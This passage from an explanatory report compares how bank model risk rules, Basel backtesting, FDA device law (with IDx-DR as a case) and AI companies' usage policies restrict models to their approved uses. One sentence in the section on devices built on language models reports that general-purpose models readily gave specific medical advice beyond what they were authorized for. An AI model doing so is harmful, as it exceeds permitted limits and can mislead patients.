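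Developers may also find it hard to translate flight conditions into limits on the model's data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies such monitoring to camera-based landing, notes that the two do not always match. An aircraft could be at a permitted altitude in permitted weather while wet tarmac produces reflections that were absent from the training images. Torens and colleagues addressed part of this problem by also checking each image's brightness, color saturation and complexity against both fixed limits and the training images.

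The 2024 paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes them as the first part of a two-stage proposal. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by August 12. This issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

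Both documents were still proposals when EASA (2026) described them in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. The paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect drift and declining performance after deployment, and what the system should not be used for. It leaves applicants to propose the method and provide evidence that it works.

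## How do banks hold a model to its approved use?

Bank regulators are ahead of the aviation authorities here. Banks have a formal process, model risk management, for deciding what each model may be used for. A bank's model might estimate the chance that a borrower will default, or how much a portfolio could lose in a day. Model risk is the danger that the bank loses money because the model is wrong or is used for something it doesn't suit. American regulators described the process in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7, which they replaced in April 2026 with the shorter and looser SR 26-2. Under the much stricter international rules on trading risk, a bank whose model fails a daily test must hold more capital, and a trading desk can lose permission to use its model.

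### Inventory, validation and approval

A bank starts with an inventory of the models it is using or developing. Before a model goes into use, independent validators examine its design and data and compare its estimates with real outcomes. A committee or senior manager then approves it for a named use, sometimes with conditions. Approval for business loans, for example, does not cover credit cards. Once the model is in use, staff monitor its accuracy and any drift in its inputs.

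Regulators use the term *effective challenge* for criticism that can change the result. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), the critics need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. Standing is probably the hardest to secure, because another department usually loses business when a model is restricted.

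In January 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new model that roughly halved the reported risk of a credit derivatives portfolio on which the bank's London traders lost about $6 billion that year. Staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets. The bank's own investigation later found that the reviewers had recognized the danger of errors and asked for the calculation to be automated as a condition of approval. But the model could run without meeting that condition, and the unit went on using the spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller.

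### One credit model, from finding to restriction

Suppose a bank builds a model for business loans of up to $250,000. The model estimates the probability that a firm will default within a year, and the lending system approves applications automatically if the estimate is below 5%. The validators test it on 10,000 past loans that the developers had set aside. It predicts 304 defaults, and there were 326, which looks acceptable. Then they split the loans by the age of the firm:

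| Age of firm | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years or more | 9,600 | 288 (3.0%) | 290 (3.0%) |
| Under two years | 400 | 16 (4.0%) | 36 (9.0%) |

If young firms had a true default rate of 4%, 400 independent loans would produce 36 or more defaults less than once in 10,000 tries. The developers object that defaults in one bad year can be linked, and that the pandemic distorted the figures. The validators remove the loans from 2020, which leaves 300 loans to young firms, with 12 predicted defaults and 25 actual ones. The model still predicts only about half the actual defaults.

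The developers then offer to double the estimate for young firms. The validators disagree, because with 25 defaults in 300 loans the true rate could be from about 5.5% to 12%. The committee approves the model only for firms at least two years old. Younger firms go to a loan officer, who decides without a score.

The bank records the restriction in the inventory, and a programmer adds it to the lending system, which reads the company's registration date from the public company register. If the date is missing or less than two years ago, the system withholds the score. Before launch, the validators test this with made-up applications and find that a company registered in 2019 and left dormant would count as seven years old, although it has never traded. So the bank switches to the date of the company's first tax return.

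After launch, the model's owner reports every quarter on defaults, the number of young firms, and any cases where staff overrode the block. The sales department can ask to lift the restriction, but it needs new evidence. If loan officers approve 200 young firms a year, the bank will have 600 more loans after three years and must wait a fourth year to learn how the last ones turned out. A manager who wants to use the score to set credit card limits needs a separate validation, since nobody has tested whether it predicts missed card payments.

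### The American guidance, old and new

The 2011 guidance would have supported nearly every step the committee took in this example. SR 26-2 keeps its ideas but drops or softens much of the detail about restrictions.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Should record each model's purpose, its use and any restrictions | Contains enough information to understand the risks |
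| Serious faults found in validation | Bar the model, or allow it only under very tight constraints until the bank fixes the faults | Consider whether corrective action is warranted |
| Use before validation is complete | Tell users and management; set deadlines and limits on use for temporary exceptions | Tell those affected and choose controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring |
| Authority | Control staff should be able to restrict models and monitor the limits | Critics need the standing to bring about changes |
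| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how it changes |

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies write that using a model outside its approved purpose "introduces additional uncertainty and risk". They call it sound practice to consider further analysis of the new use and to review existing controls. They also warn that an accurate model can be high-risk if misapplied. A validator could cite these passages to a reluctant manager, but they don't oblige the manager to stop the unapproved use.

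The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. They say that it sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. SR 11-7 was also guidance, so this is a smaller change than it seems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already adopted a rule on the status of guidance in 2021. Under that rule, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, examiners must not issue "matters requiring attention", their usual written demand for a correction, merely because a bank departed from guidance.

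A footnote to SR 26-2 preserves the agencies' stronger power to act when a bank manages model risk so poorly that it breaks the law or engages in "unsafe or unsound practices". An unsafe or unsound practice is, roughly, conduct so imprudent that it exposes the bank to abnormal risk of loss. In January 2013, after JPMorgan had already lost money on trades, the OCC issued an order against the bank that listed inadequate model risk management among the failings behind the loss. A regulator could use the power before a loss, but it would have to argue that the conduct itself endangered the bank, which is much harder than showing that the bank had ignored a written limit on a model's use.

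### Models outside the guidance

In another footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional machine learning model that estimates defaults, but not a language model that reads the same loan file and recommends a decision. For the language model, the Federal Reserve refers banks to their own risk management and governance practices. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that this leaves bankers to settle many concerns about AI, particularly agentic AI, on their own. Novelty is a reason to avoid detailed rules, but a weak reason to leave out general principles such as validating a model before use, which banks may well apply anyway.

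In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* said the request was still planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. Meanwhile, regulators have been questioning banks privately. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three American regulators were asking, among other things, whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

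On November 4, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI systems, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a presidential order, the OCC uses that term for what the law already calls artificial intelligence. The framework advises examiners to consider the consequences of a system's failure before its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

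The framework's first component is a system's defined purpose and permitted use. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is and isn't designed to do, who may use it, what data it may read, what actions it may take, and when a person should review or suspend it. That list would make a good first draft of a gateway's rules. But the documentation is optional, and the law firm notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations.

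### Restrictions in Britain and Canada

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority is more explicit about restrictions. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to calculate capital with their own models. If validation reveals significant deficiencies, or a model breaches an important performance threshold, the authority expects the bank to consider restricting the model, for example by allowing it only under strict controls or prohibiting it for particular purposes. Exceptions should be temporary. The bank also has to make a named senior manager responsible for the process, so the authority knows who is accountable if a restriction isn't enforced.

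Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its revised guideline, E-23, in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks and explicitly includes AI. Institutions should record each model's approved uses and limitations in their model inventory, much as the US guidance SR 11-7 recommended. Neither country's regulator sets a numerical threshold at which a bank must stop using a credit model. Banks set their own, and the supervisor judges whether they are reasonable.

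### The daily test for trading models

In its 2021 rule on guidance, the OCC also said it intended to limit the use of numerical thresholds, or "bright-lines". The Basel rules on market risk, by contrast, depend on them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and regulators agree on minimum standards, introduced a test called backtesting in 1996. The committee's standards become binding on banks when each country writes them into its own rules.

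A bank must hold capital against losses on its trading. It may calculate the amount with its own model if its supervisor agrees. The bank has an incentive to choose a model that understates the risk, because lower estimates reduce the capital it must hold. Backtesting counteracts this by comparing the model's loss estimates with actual trading results.

Every day, the model produces a figure called *value at risk*, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If the figure is $20 million and the bank loses $23 million, the day counts as an exception. Under the current standard, the bank compares the figure with both its actual result and the result it would have had if it had held the previous day's positions unchanged. It counts the exceptions separately for each comparison, and the higher count applies. A day also counts as an exception if the bank cannot produce one of the figures.

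Over 250 trading days, about a year, a correct model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. The supervisor places the model in a green, yellow (now called "amber") or red zone based on its number of exceptions. Each zone determines a multiplier, which the bank applies to the model's average risk estimate to calculate the capital it needs. The current standard uses lower multipliers than the original because it also measures risk more severely.

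| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current standard | Chance for a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89.2% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 6.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 2.7% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.0% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.3% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.08% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.03% |

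If the average estimate is $100 million, the bank needs $150 million in the green zone under the current scale, $170 million after a fifth exception and $200 million in the red zone. In the yellow zone, supervisors can consider the cause, since a mistake in the model is more serious than bad luck. In the red zone, they presume the model is at fault and can forbid the bank to use it.

The last column of the table follows from the binomial formula. If a correct model has a 1% chance of an exception each day, and the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is:

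```
P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4)
  = 8.1% + 20.5% + 25.7% + 21.5% + 13.4% = 89.2%

P(5 or more) = 100% − 89.2% = 10.8%
```

So in any one year, a bank with a correct model has about a one in nine chance of a higher multiplier. Over five separate years, the chance of at least one such penalty is 1 − 0.892^5, or about 43%. Using the higher of two counts raises both figures slightly.

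The Basel Committee accepted this because a higher threshold for penalties would let too many bad models through. If a bank's losses exceed its value at risk on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, its model still has a 44% chance of finishing the year in the green zone. With only 250 observations, no threshold separates such a model well from a correct one, so the committee set a penalty that starts small and rises as evidence against the model accumulates. A correct model has only about one chance in 4,000 of reaching the red zone.

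### How a trading desk loses its permission

Under the current standard, a supervisor grants each trading desk (the team that trades one group of products) permission to calculate its capital with its own model. A desk loses this permission if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 1% level or more than 30 at the 2.5% level. It must then use the *standardised approach*, a formula with risk weights set by the regulators, which usually requires more capital. The desk can continue trading and using its own model to manage risk internally.

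These limits are lenient. A correct model would have more than 12 exceptions about twice in a million years. A model that has five times as many exceptions as it should, on 5% of days, would still have 12 or fewer in slightly over half of all years. A bad model is more likely to fail the second test, *profit and loss attribution*, which compares the desk's daily result from the bank's full pricing systems with the result from the simplified risk model.

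For example, a desk might buy one grade of crude oil and sell another, hoping to profit from the difference in price. If the risk model uses a single oil price, the two positions cancel out and the model shows almost no gain or loss on any day, while the pricing systems show real gains and losses. Backtesting might miss this for months if the price difference moved little, but the attribution test would reveal it.

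The test uses two statistics over 250 days. The first is the rank correlation between the two series, which is 1 if they order the days identically. The second, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The zones are:

| Zone | Rank correlation | Largest gap | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | Below 0.09 | The desk keeps its model |
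| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | The desk keeps its model with a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | Above 0.12 | The desk moves to the standardised approach |

A desk needs both statistics to be green, but one red result is enough to lose permission.

Countries have been slow to adopt the new standard. The Basel Committee published it in January 2016 with a start date of January 2019, which it later moved to January 2022 and then, because of the pandemic, to January 2023. Canada and Japan applied it to their large banks in 2024. In 2025, the EU postponed its version to January 2027, and Britain proposed to start the part on banks' own models in January 2028. American regulators proposed a version in 2023 but did not adopt it, and their existing rules use the 1996 multipliers. Regulators therefore have long experience with the penalties for exceptions but little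 with the tests for individual desks. Some banks have decided that the new tests make their own models too expensive and plan to use the standardised approach for most desks.

### Why a penalty can be automatic here

A trading model is unusually easy to supervise because the bank learns the next day whether its loss exceeded the model's estimate. The result is already in the accounts, so nobody has to judge whether the model's answer was good. Banks must also calculate the standardised figure as a fallback, even for desks that have permission to use their own models, so a supervisor can withdraw permission without interrupting the business. The supervisor's legal power over the bank's capital gives the bank a reason to fix the model before the tenth exception.

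Even so, the penalty has not always been automatic. When markets fell in March 2020, many banks had several exceptions within a few weeks. Volatile days tend to follow one another, which violates the independence assumption behind the 10.8% figure. Higher multipliers would have forced banks to find more capital during a crisis. The EU changed its law so that supervisors could disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not come from faults in the model, and the British regulator let banks offset the increase. This was reasonable, but it depended on supervisors being able to tell whether exceptions came from a faulty model or from unusual market conditions.

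The small-business credit model has the loan officer as a fallback, and the bank has a supervisor, but loan outcomes arrive slowly. The bank needs two years to learn how all the loans it made in one year performed over their first 12 months, while a trading desk collects 250 results a year. The bank can count the bad loans that the model let through, but it never learns whether the firms it turned down would have repaid. Because an economic downturn can cause many defaults at once, a sound model would often breach a fixed limit on defaults.

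Other deployers lack more than this. The hospital with the readmission score knows within weeks who came back, and its doctors can decide without the score, but no authority raises its costs when the score is wrong. The clinics that used Nabla's transcription tool could not have counted errors, because Nabla had deleted the recordings. A bank that uses a language model to answer customers' questions can keep every conversation, but someone has to read the answers and decide which were wrong. A bank that marks its own answers has an incentive to find few errors. It could hire outside reviewers to grade a random sample of 250 answers each month and agree in advance to return the work to staff after a set number of errors. Neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework requires American banks to do this. The table of probabilities would apply almost unchanged to such a sample if 1% were an acceptable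 error rate.

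## What does intended use restrict in a medical device?

American medical device law mostly restricts the seller, whereas a bank that restricts a model is limiting its own use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a device for the purpose the company has stated, but a doctor who buys the device may use it for something else.

### How a stated purpose becomes a legal limit

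Under FDA regulations, intended use depends on the seller's "objective intent". The agency infers this from labels, advertisements, statements by sales staff, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. For example, an app that records sleep to encourage healthy habits is generally not a medical device. If the company advertises the same app, with no change to its code, for detecting sleep apnea, it becomes a medical device.

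The FDA can treat a product as a medical device even if its maker disclaims medical use. In July 2025, the agency sent a warning letter to Whoop, a maker of fitness bands, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. Whoop had presented it as a wellness feature, but the FDA said that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high blood pressure. The agency has since relaxed its guidance on wellness products, so it might now treat such a feature more leniently.

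The *indications for use* are more specific than the intended use because they name the condition and the patients. For example, software whose intended use is screening photographs of the retina for disease might be indicated only for adults with diabetes.

A device's intended use and its indications for use both affect how it reaches the market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through the 510(k) procedure. Under 510(k), the maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, which includes having the same intended use. If there is no such device and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request. The FDA then creates a new category of device, with rules that later products in that category must also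 meet. In either case, the evidence has to support the indications, so the FDA compares the validated scope with the seller's claims before the sale, a check that nobody does for a Gemini model card.

A maker that wants to sell its device for a substantially different purpose needs a new authorization. If it sells the device for that purpose without one, the device is legally "adulterated" or "misbranded". The FDA usually starts with a warning letter, but the government can also seize products, seek an injunction or prosecute. The government's power to restrict what companies say about unapproved uses is less certain. In 2012, a federal appeals court overturned a drug salesman's conviction for promoting an unapproved use because it violated his right to free speech. The FDA now has guidance on how companies may send doctors scientific articles about such uses.

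### Why a doctor may go further

Using a device outside its indications is called *off-label* use. By statute, the FDA's device powers do not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient "for any condition or disease". The practitioner can still be sued for malpractice, an insurer may refuse to pay, and a hospital can forbid off-label use.

Since 2021, the FDA's regulation has stated that a maker does not intend an unapproved use of an authorized device merely because it knows that doctors use the device that way. A maker could therefore learn that half of its customers ignore an age limit without having to seek approval for younger patients. When the FDA clears a device through 510(k), it can require a warning about a likely and harmful off-label use, but the warning only informs doctors and does not prevent that use. The maker could have the software enforce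 such limits, but the definition of intended use does not require it to.

### Intended purpose in Europe

The EU's medical device regulation defines a device's *intended purpose* as the use stated in the manufacturer's label, instructions, sales materials and clinical evaluation. This definition relies more on the manufacturer's own documents than the American one does. The regulation also forbids manufacturers from suggesting uses outside the purpose for which the device was assessed.

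Under another provision, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. This clearly applies to a distributor that relabels an adult device for children, but it is less clear when it would apply to a hospital that makes an off-label use routine. National law largely governs individual treatment decisions, and it can be stricter than American law. Germany's ordinance for operators, for instance, allows devices to be operated and used only according to their intended purpose. The EU's AI Act will add separate duties for organizations that use high-risk AI.

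### IDx-DR, a device that diagnoses without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness. IDx-DR, now sold in the United States as LumineticsCore, detects more-than-mild retinopathy from photographs without needing a doctor to read them. A primary care clinic can use it to decide which patients to send to an eye specialist. When the FDA authorized it through its De Novo pathway in April 2018, it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorized in any field of medicine.

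IDx-DR may be used for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only with the Topcon NW400 camera, according to the FDA summary reproduced on the consultancy Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page. The maker's label, Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, sets the minimum age at 22, because the FDA counts younger patients as pediatric when it reviews devices. It also excludes patients who are pregnant, have symptoms such as blurred vision, or have had retinal surgery or laser treatment.

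The evidence comes from a trial in 2017, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe. It enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, which an independent reading center graded. Of the 892 patients who completed the procedures, 40 had no grade from the reading center and 33 got no result from IDx-DR. The other 819 were divided as follows:

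| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |

IDx-DR therefore found 87.4% of the patients with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89.5% of those without it (specificity). The trial had deliberately recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes. After adjustment for this, the main results were a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the true figure could be below the target. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75%.

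IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder of the company. To limit the company's influence, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial and withheld the results from IDx until the data were final.

### Which limits the software enforces

IDx-DR checks four photographs, two of each eye, before it looks for disease. Separate detectors check whether the photographs show the right part of the retina and whether focus, color and exposure are adequate. In the trial, the operator had up to three attempts to take adequate photographs. If all three failed, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and had up to three more. If those also failed, IDx-DR reported insufficient quality and gave no diagnosis.

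Among patients with a grade from the reading center, 96.1% eventually had usable images. Almost two thirds got them with the first set, but 23.6% needed the drops. Of the 33 patients without a result, ten had the disease, a slightly higher share than among the rest. If a clinic sent such patients home, it would find 173 of the 208 people with the disease, or 83%. The instructions on the label are therefore to retest patients without a result or refer them to an eye specialist.

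The software knows very little about the patient. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a copy of a clearance from 2022, states that the analysis needs no information other than the images. The limits therefore divide roughly like this:

| Limit | Enforced by | How |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs of the correct area | Software | It withholds the result |
| Detection of diabetic retinopathy only | Software, in part | It has no output for other diseases, but staff must not treat a negative result as a full eye exam |
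| Topcon NW400 camera | Staff | They choose the camera |
| Age 22 or over | Staff | They check the patient's record |
| Diabetes, with no earlier retinopathy diagnosis | Staff | They check the record or ask |
| No pregnancy, visual symptoms or past retinal treatment | Staff | They check the record or ask |
| Trained operator | Maker and clinic | The maker must provide training; the clinic decides who takes the photographs |
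| Referral after a positive or missing result | Staff | They arrange it |

A clinic could automate several of the staff's checks with a gateway that reads the patient's record, as the hospital did for its readmission score. Age would be easy to check this way, but blurred vision would be harder because it may not be in the record until someone asks about it.

In the German study *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) examined 875 hospital patients with diabetes, aged 8 to 92. Staff used no eye drops, could not retake photographs that the software rejected, and took some photographs with a Zeiss camera. They also included patients who had already had laser treatment. All of this is outside the American label or the trial's procedure, though European terms may differ. The version in the study also reported four grades of disease, whereas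 the American version reports only whether there is more than mild disease.

Only 63.4% of the patients got a result. For 10.5%, staff could not take the photographs, and for 26.1%, the software rejected them. These groups account for all the patients, so the software apparently did not exclude anyone because of age or camera. The lack of eye drops probably explains much of the gap from the American trial's 96.1%, since almost a quarter of patients in that trial had needed them. In the German study, only 32% of patients whose pupils measured less than three millimeters got a result. Of the results, 41.0% were more severe than the specialist's finding and 4.8% were milder.

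The study also suggests that "trained operator" is a condition that can lapse. The software rejected 46.9% of a medical student's photographs on the first day and none on the fourth. After a 196-day break, it rejected 18.8%. A clinic that records only whether staff completed the training would miss this decline.

The quality check worked in Germany, in that it withheld many doubtful results. But the label's other patient and equipment limits had no effect unless a person applied them.

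### Adult devices and children

The FDA's summary of IDx-DR states that the company submitted no data to support its use in children. Risa Wolf and colleagues at Johns Hopkins have since tested it on 310 people with diabetes aged 5 to 21, and reported the results in 2021. Sensitivity was 85.7%, but so few of them had diabetic retinopathy that the true figure could be from 42% to nearly 100%. Specificity was 79.3%, clearly worse than in adults. Abràmoff and colleagues had already seen more false alarms in patients under 65, and suggested that the software can mistake a shiny membrane, common in younger eyes, for a sign of disease.

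At those rates, if 2% of young patients had the disease, only about 8% of positive results would be correct. That is a reason to enforce the age limit, but enforcing it could also mean that fewer young people get their eyes examined. In a 2024 randomized trial by Wolf and colleagues, all 81 young people offered IDx-DR at their diabetes clinic completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of the 83 who received a referral and some education. A false positive usually sends a child to an eye exam, which most children with diabetes need at some point anyway. A missed case is more serious, and the studies contain too few cases to show how often the device misses one.

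In another example, Hyun Joo Shin and colleagues (2022) ran software approved for adults on children's chest X-rays in South Korea. It did well once they excluded children aged two or under and ignored its warnings of an enlarged heart. A hospital could use that result to write a better restriction than "adults only", allowing the software for patients over two and hiding its enlarged-heart warnings for children.

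The general argument for allowing off-label use is that makers have little commercial reason to test devices on children, so a strict ban would leave many children without a device. The American Academy of Pediatrics has defended the practice where doctors have sound evidence for it. The argument is strongest when a specialist knows why a child differs from the tested adults and can check the device's answer. It is weaker for an autonomous device in a general clinic, where there may be nobody on site who can read the photograph. There is little data on how often hospitals use AI devices off-label or how many patients this harms.

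### Changing a device after authorization

When the maker of IDx-DR replaced the software's image-quality check, it had to file a new 510(k). The application was dated September 2021, and the FDA cleared the change in June 2022. On images from the original trial, sensitivity and specificity barely changed, while the share of patients for whom the software produced a result fell from 96.35% to 95.18%.

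A *predetermined change control plan* can avoid such a wait. Congress authorized these plans in 2022. According to the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission for each one.

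Suppose the maker of a retinal device wants to add a second camera later. In its plan, the maker might commit to photographing 300 patients with both cameras and releasing the update only if the results agree for at least 97% of them and the new camera leaves no more than 5% without a result. If the update passes, the maker changes the label and releases the update. If only 94% agree, the label still limits the device to the original camera. The maker could not use the plan to turn the device into a glaucoma test, because planned changes have to stay within the intended use.

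This is one of the better ways to handle a stated limitation, because it specifies in advance what evidence is needed to lift the limitation. It resembles the bank's rule for lending to young firms, except that an outside authority has agreed to the test. But the FDA does not review the results before each release, so the approach depends heavily on how precisely the plan defines failure and how honestly the maker reports it.

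### The FDA's draft model card

In January 2025, the FDA proposed that makers of AI devices use model cards. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), advises makers to explain a model's inputs and outputs, development data, performance (including in subgroups of patients), and known limitations. A model card would be one way to present this information to users. The draft includes an example card and shows how a card could appear in the public summary of a 510(k).

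The card would resemble the ones on Hugging Face, but it could have more legal weight. If it were part of a device's labeling, the FDA could use it as evidence of intended use, and a false statement in it could make the device misbranded. The guidance would not require anyone to write a card, because "should" in FDA guidance means recommended, not required. The FDA does not appear to have finalized the draft as of early December 2026, and even a final version would leave most limitations as text for the user to read.

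### Devices built on language models

IDx-DR can return only three results: disease detected, disease not detected, or insufficient quality, whereas a general-purpose language model can answer almost any question. If a company offers such a model to explain recovery after knee surgery, a patient may ask it about chest pain, and it may answer. The company could have tested thousands of questions about knees and still have no evidence about how the model answers questions about chest pain. Narrowing the label does not solve this problem, because the label does not change what the model can produce.

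In 2025, Gary Weissman and colleagues showed that GPT-4 and Llama 3, both old models now, readily gave the kind of specific medical advice that would make software a regulated device. Neither model had FDA authorization as a device. A company can put a filter around the model or replace some answers with fixed text, but it then has to test how often the filter fails.

Some medical software avoids FDA review because of its stated users. By law, decision-support software is not a device if, among other conditions, it gives recommendations to health professionals who can independently review the basis for them. Software that analyzes medical images, such as IDx-DR, does not qualify for this exclusion, and neither does software that advises patients directly. The FDA previously treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. In guidance revised in January 2026, it says it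 does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

This makes sense for a tool that applies a short published guideline, since a doctor can check the guideline. It is riskier for a language model, whose cited sources may not be the real basis for its answer. ONC cut its own requirements in HTI-5 and left algorithm safety to the FDA, so a hospital tool that meets the FDA's conditions may soon have neither ONC's source attributes nor FDA review.

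The FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI as of June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March, the agency gave a "breakthrough" designation to an app for patients from RecovryAI. The designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and faster review, but it does not permit sales.

The FDA's TEMPO pilot also lets selected companies offer digital devices to patients with chronic conditions while they collect evidence. In July, the FDA (2026) chose Dexcom as the first participant and said it would continue to evaluate the company's glucose program for its intended use during the pilot. *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), from the health technology site Yesil Science, reports that four companies were taking part by September. It adds that they can deploy without the standard authorization, and that critics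 object to companies largely setting their own safety boundaries. Collecting data in use could reveal questions that nobody thought to test, but patients may ask those questions before anyone knows how well the device answers them.

In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on regulating generative AI devices, which it said may introduce "unique risks". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's proposal to assess devices by how independently they act and how serious an incorrect output would be. The Chamber, a business group, supports the approach but wants it refined. The approach is difficult to apply to a general-purpose model because the seriousness of an error depends on the question. The knee surgery assistant would be low-risk when explaining how to use an ice pack and high-risk when answering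 the patient with chest pain.

RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society for regulatory professionals, reports that interested parties disagree about how the FDA should regulate these devices. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have a point, because a doctor who asks a language model an unusual question may have no way to tell that it is outside what the company tested, whereas a doctor who uses an adult heart valve in a teenager knows that the use is off-label.

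Regulators could also assess such a system more as they assess a doctor, by its general competence. A medical license does not list the questions a doctor may answer. This approach would suit a model with many uses better than a list of indications does. But Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, states license doctors.

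## How do frontier AI companies enforce their usage policies?

Most uses of a general-purpose language model need no regulator's permission, so the main limits on them are in the developer's usage policy.

### Prohibitions and conditions

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all ban child sexual abuse material, malicious hacking and fraud, but their other prohibitions differ. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, also ban real-money gambling and political campaigning. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans any use of Claude to decide whom to arrest, charge or release, while OpenAI may permit law enforcement uses after reviewing them. Anthropic and Google both ban pornography, though Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) allows for artistic or educational exceptions.

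The companies allow many professional uses under certain conditions. For Google, the table combines the general policy with the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026). An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice to others | A licensed professional must be involved | A qualified person must review it, and the recipient must know that AI was used | Not allowed through the Gemini API |
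| Legal advice to others | As for medical advice | As for medical advice | Google warns users not to rely on it |
| Decisions on jobs, credit or housing | A person must review high-stakes actions | As for medical advice | A person must supervise decisions that could seriously harm someone's rights |
| Robots and machinery | A person must review high-stakes actions involving safety components | A person must be able to stop the machine, and its safety limits must not depend on the model | No safety-critical work with the robotics models |

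Google's ban on medical advice looks the strictest, but these terms do not govern customers who use Google Cloud directly.

Anthropic defines its conditions most precisely. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the answer, a license where the law requires one, and the authority to change the answer. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions wholly in a person's favor, such as paying an insurance claim in full, but a partial payment still needs review. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* limited these conditions to consumer products, but they now apply to anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation, including a bank that scores loan applicants internally.

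Anthropic cannot see whether customers meet these conditions, which is a weakness. It receives the request and produces the answer, but it cannot tell whether a lawyer reads that answer before the client does. The rule for machinery is better designed because it requires a runtime check outside the model, although the customer has to build it. Limits on speed, force or dose "must be enforced by the equipment or a controller independent of model output".

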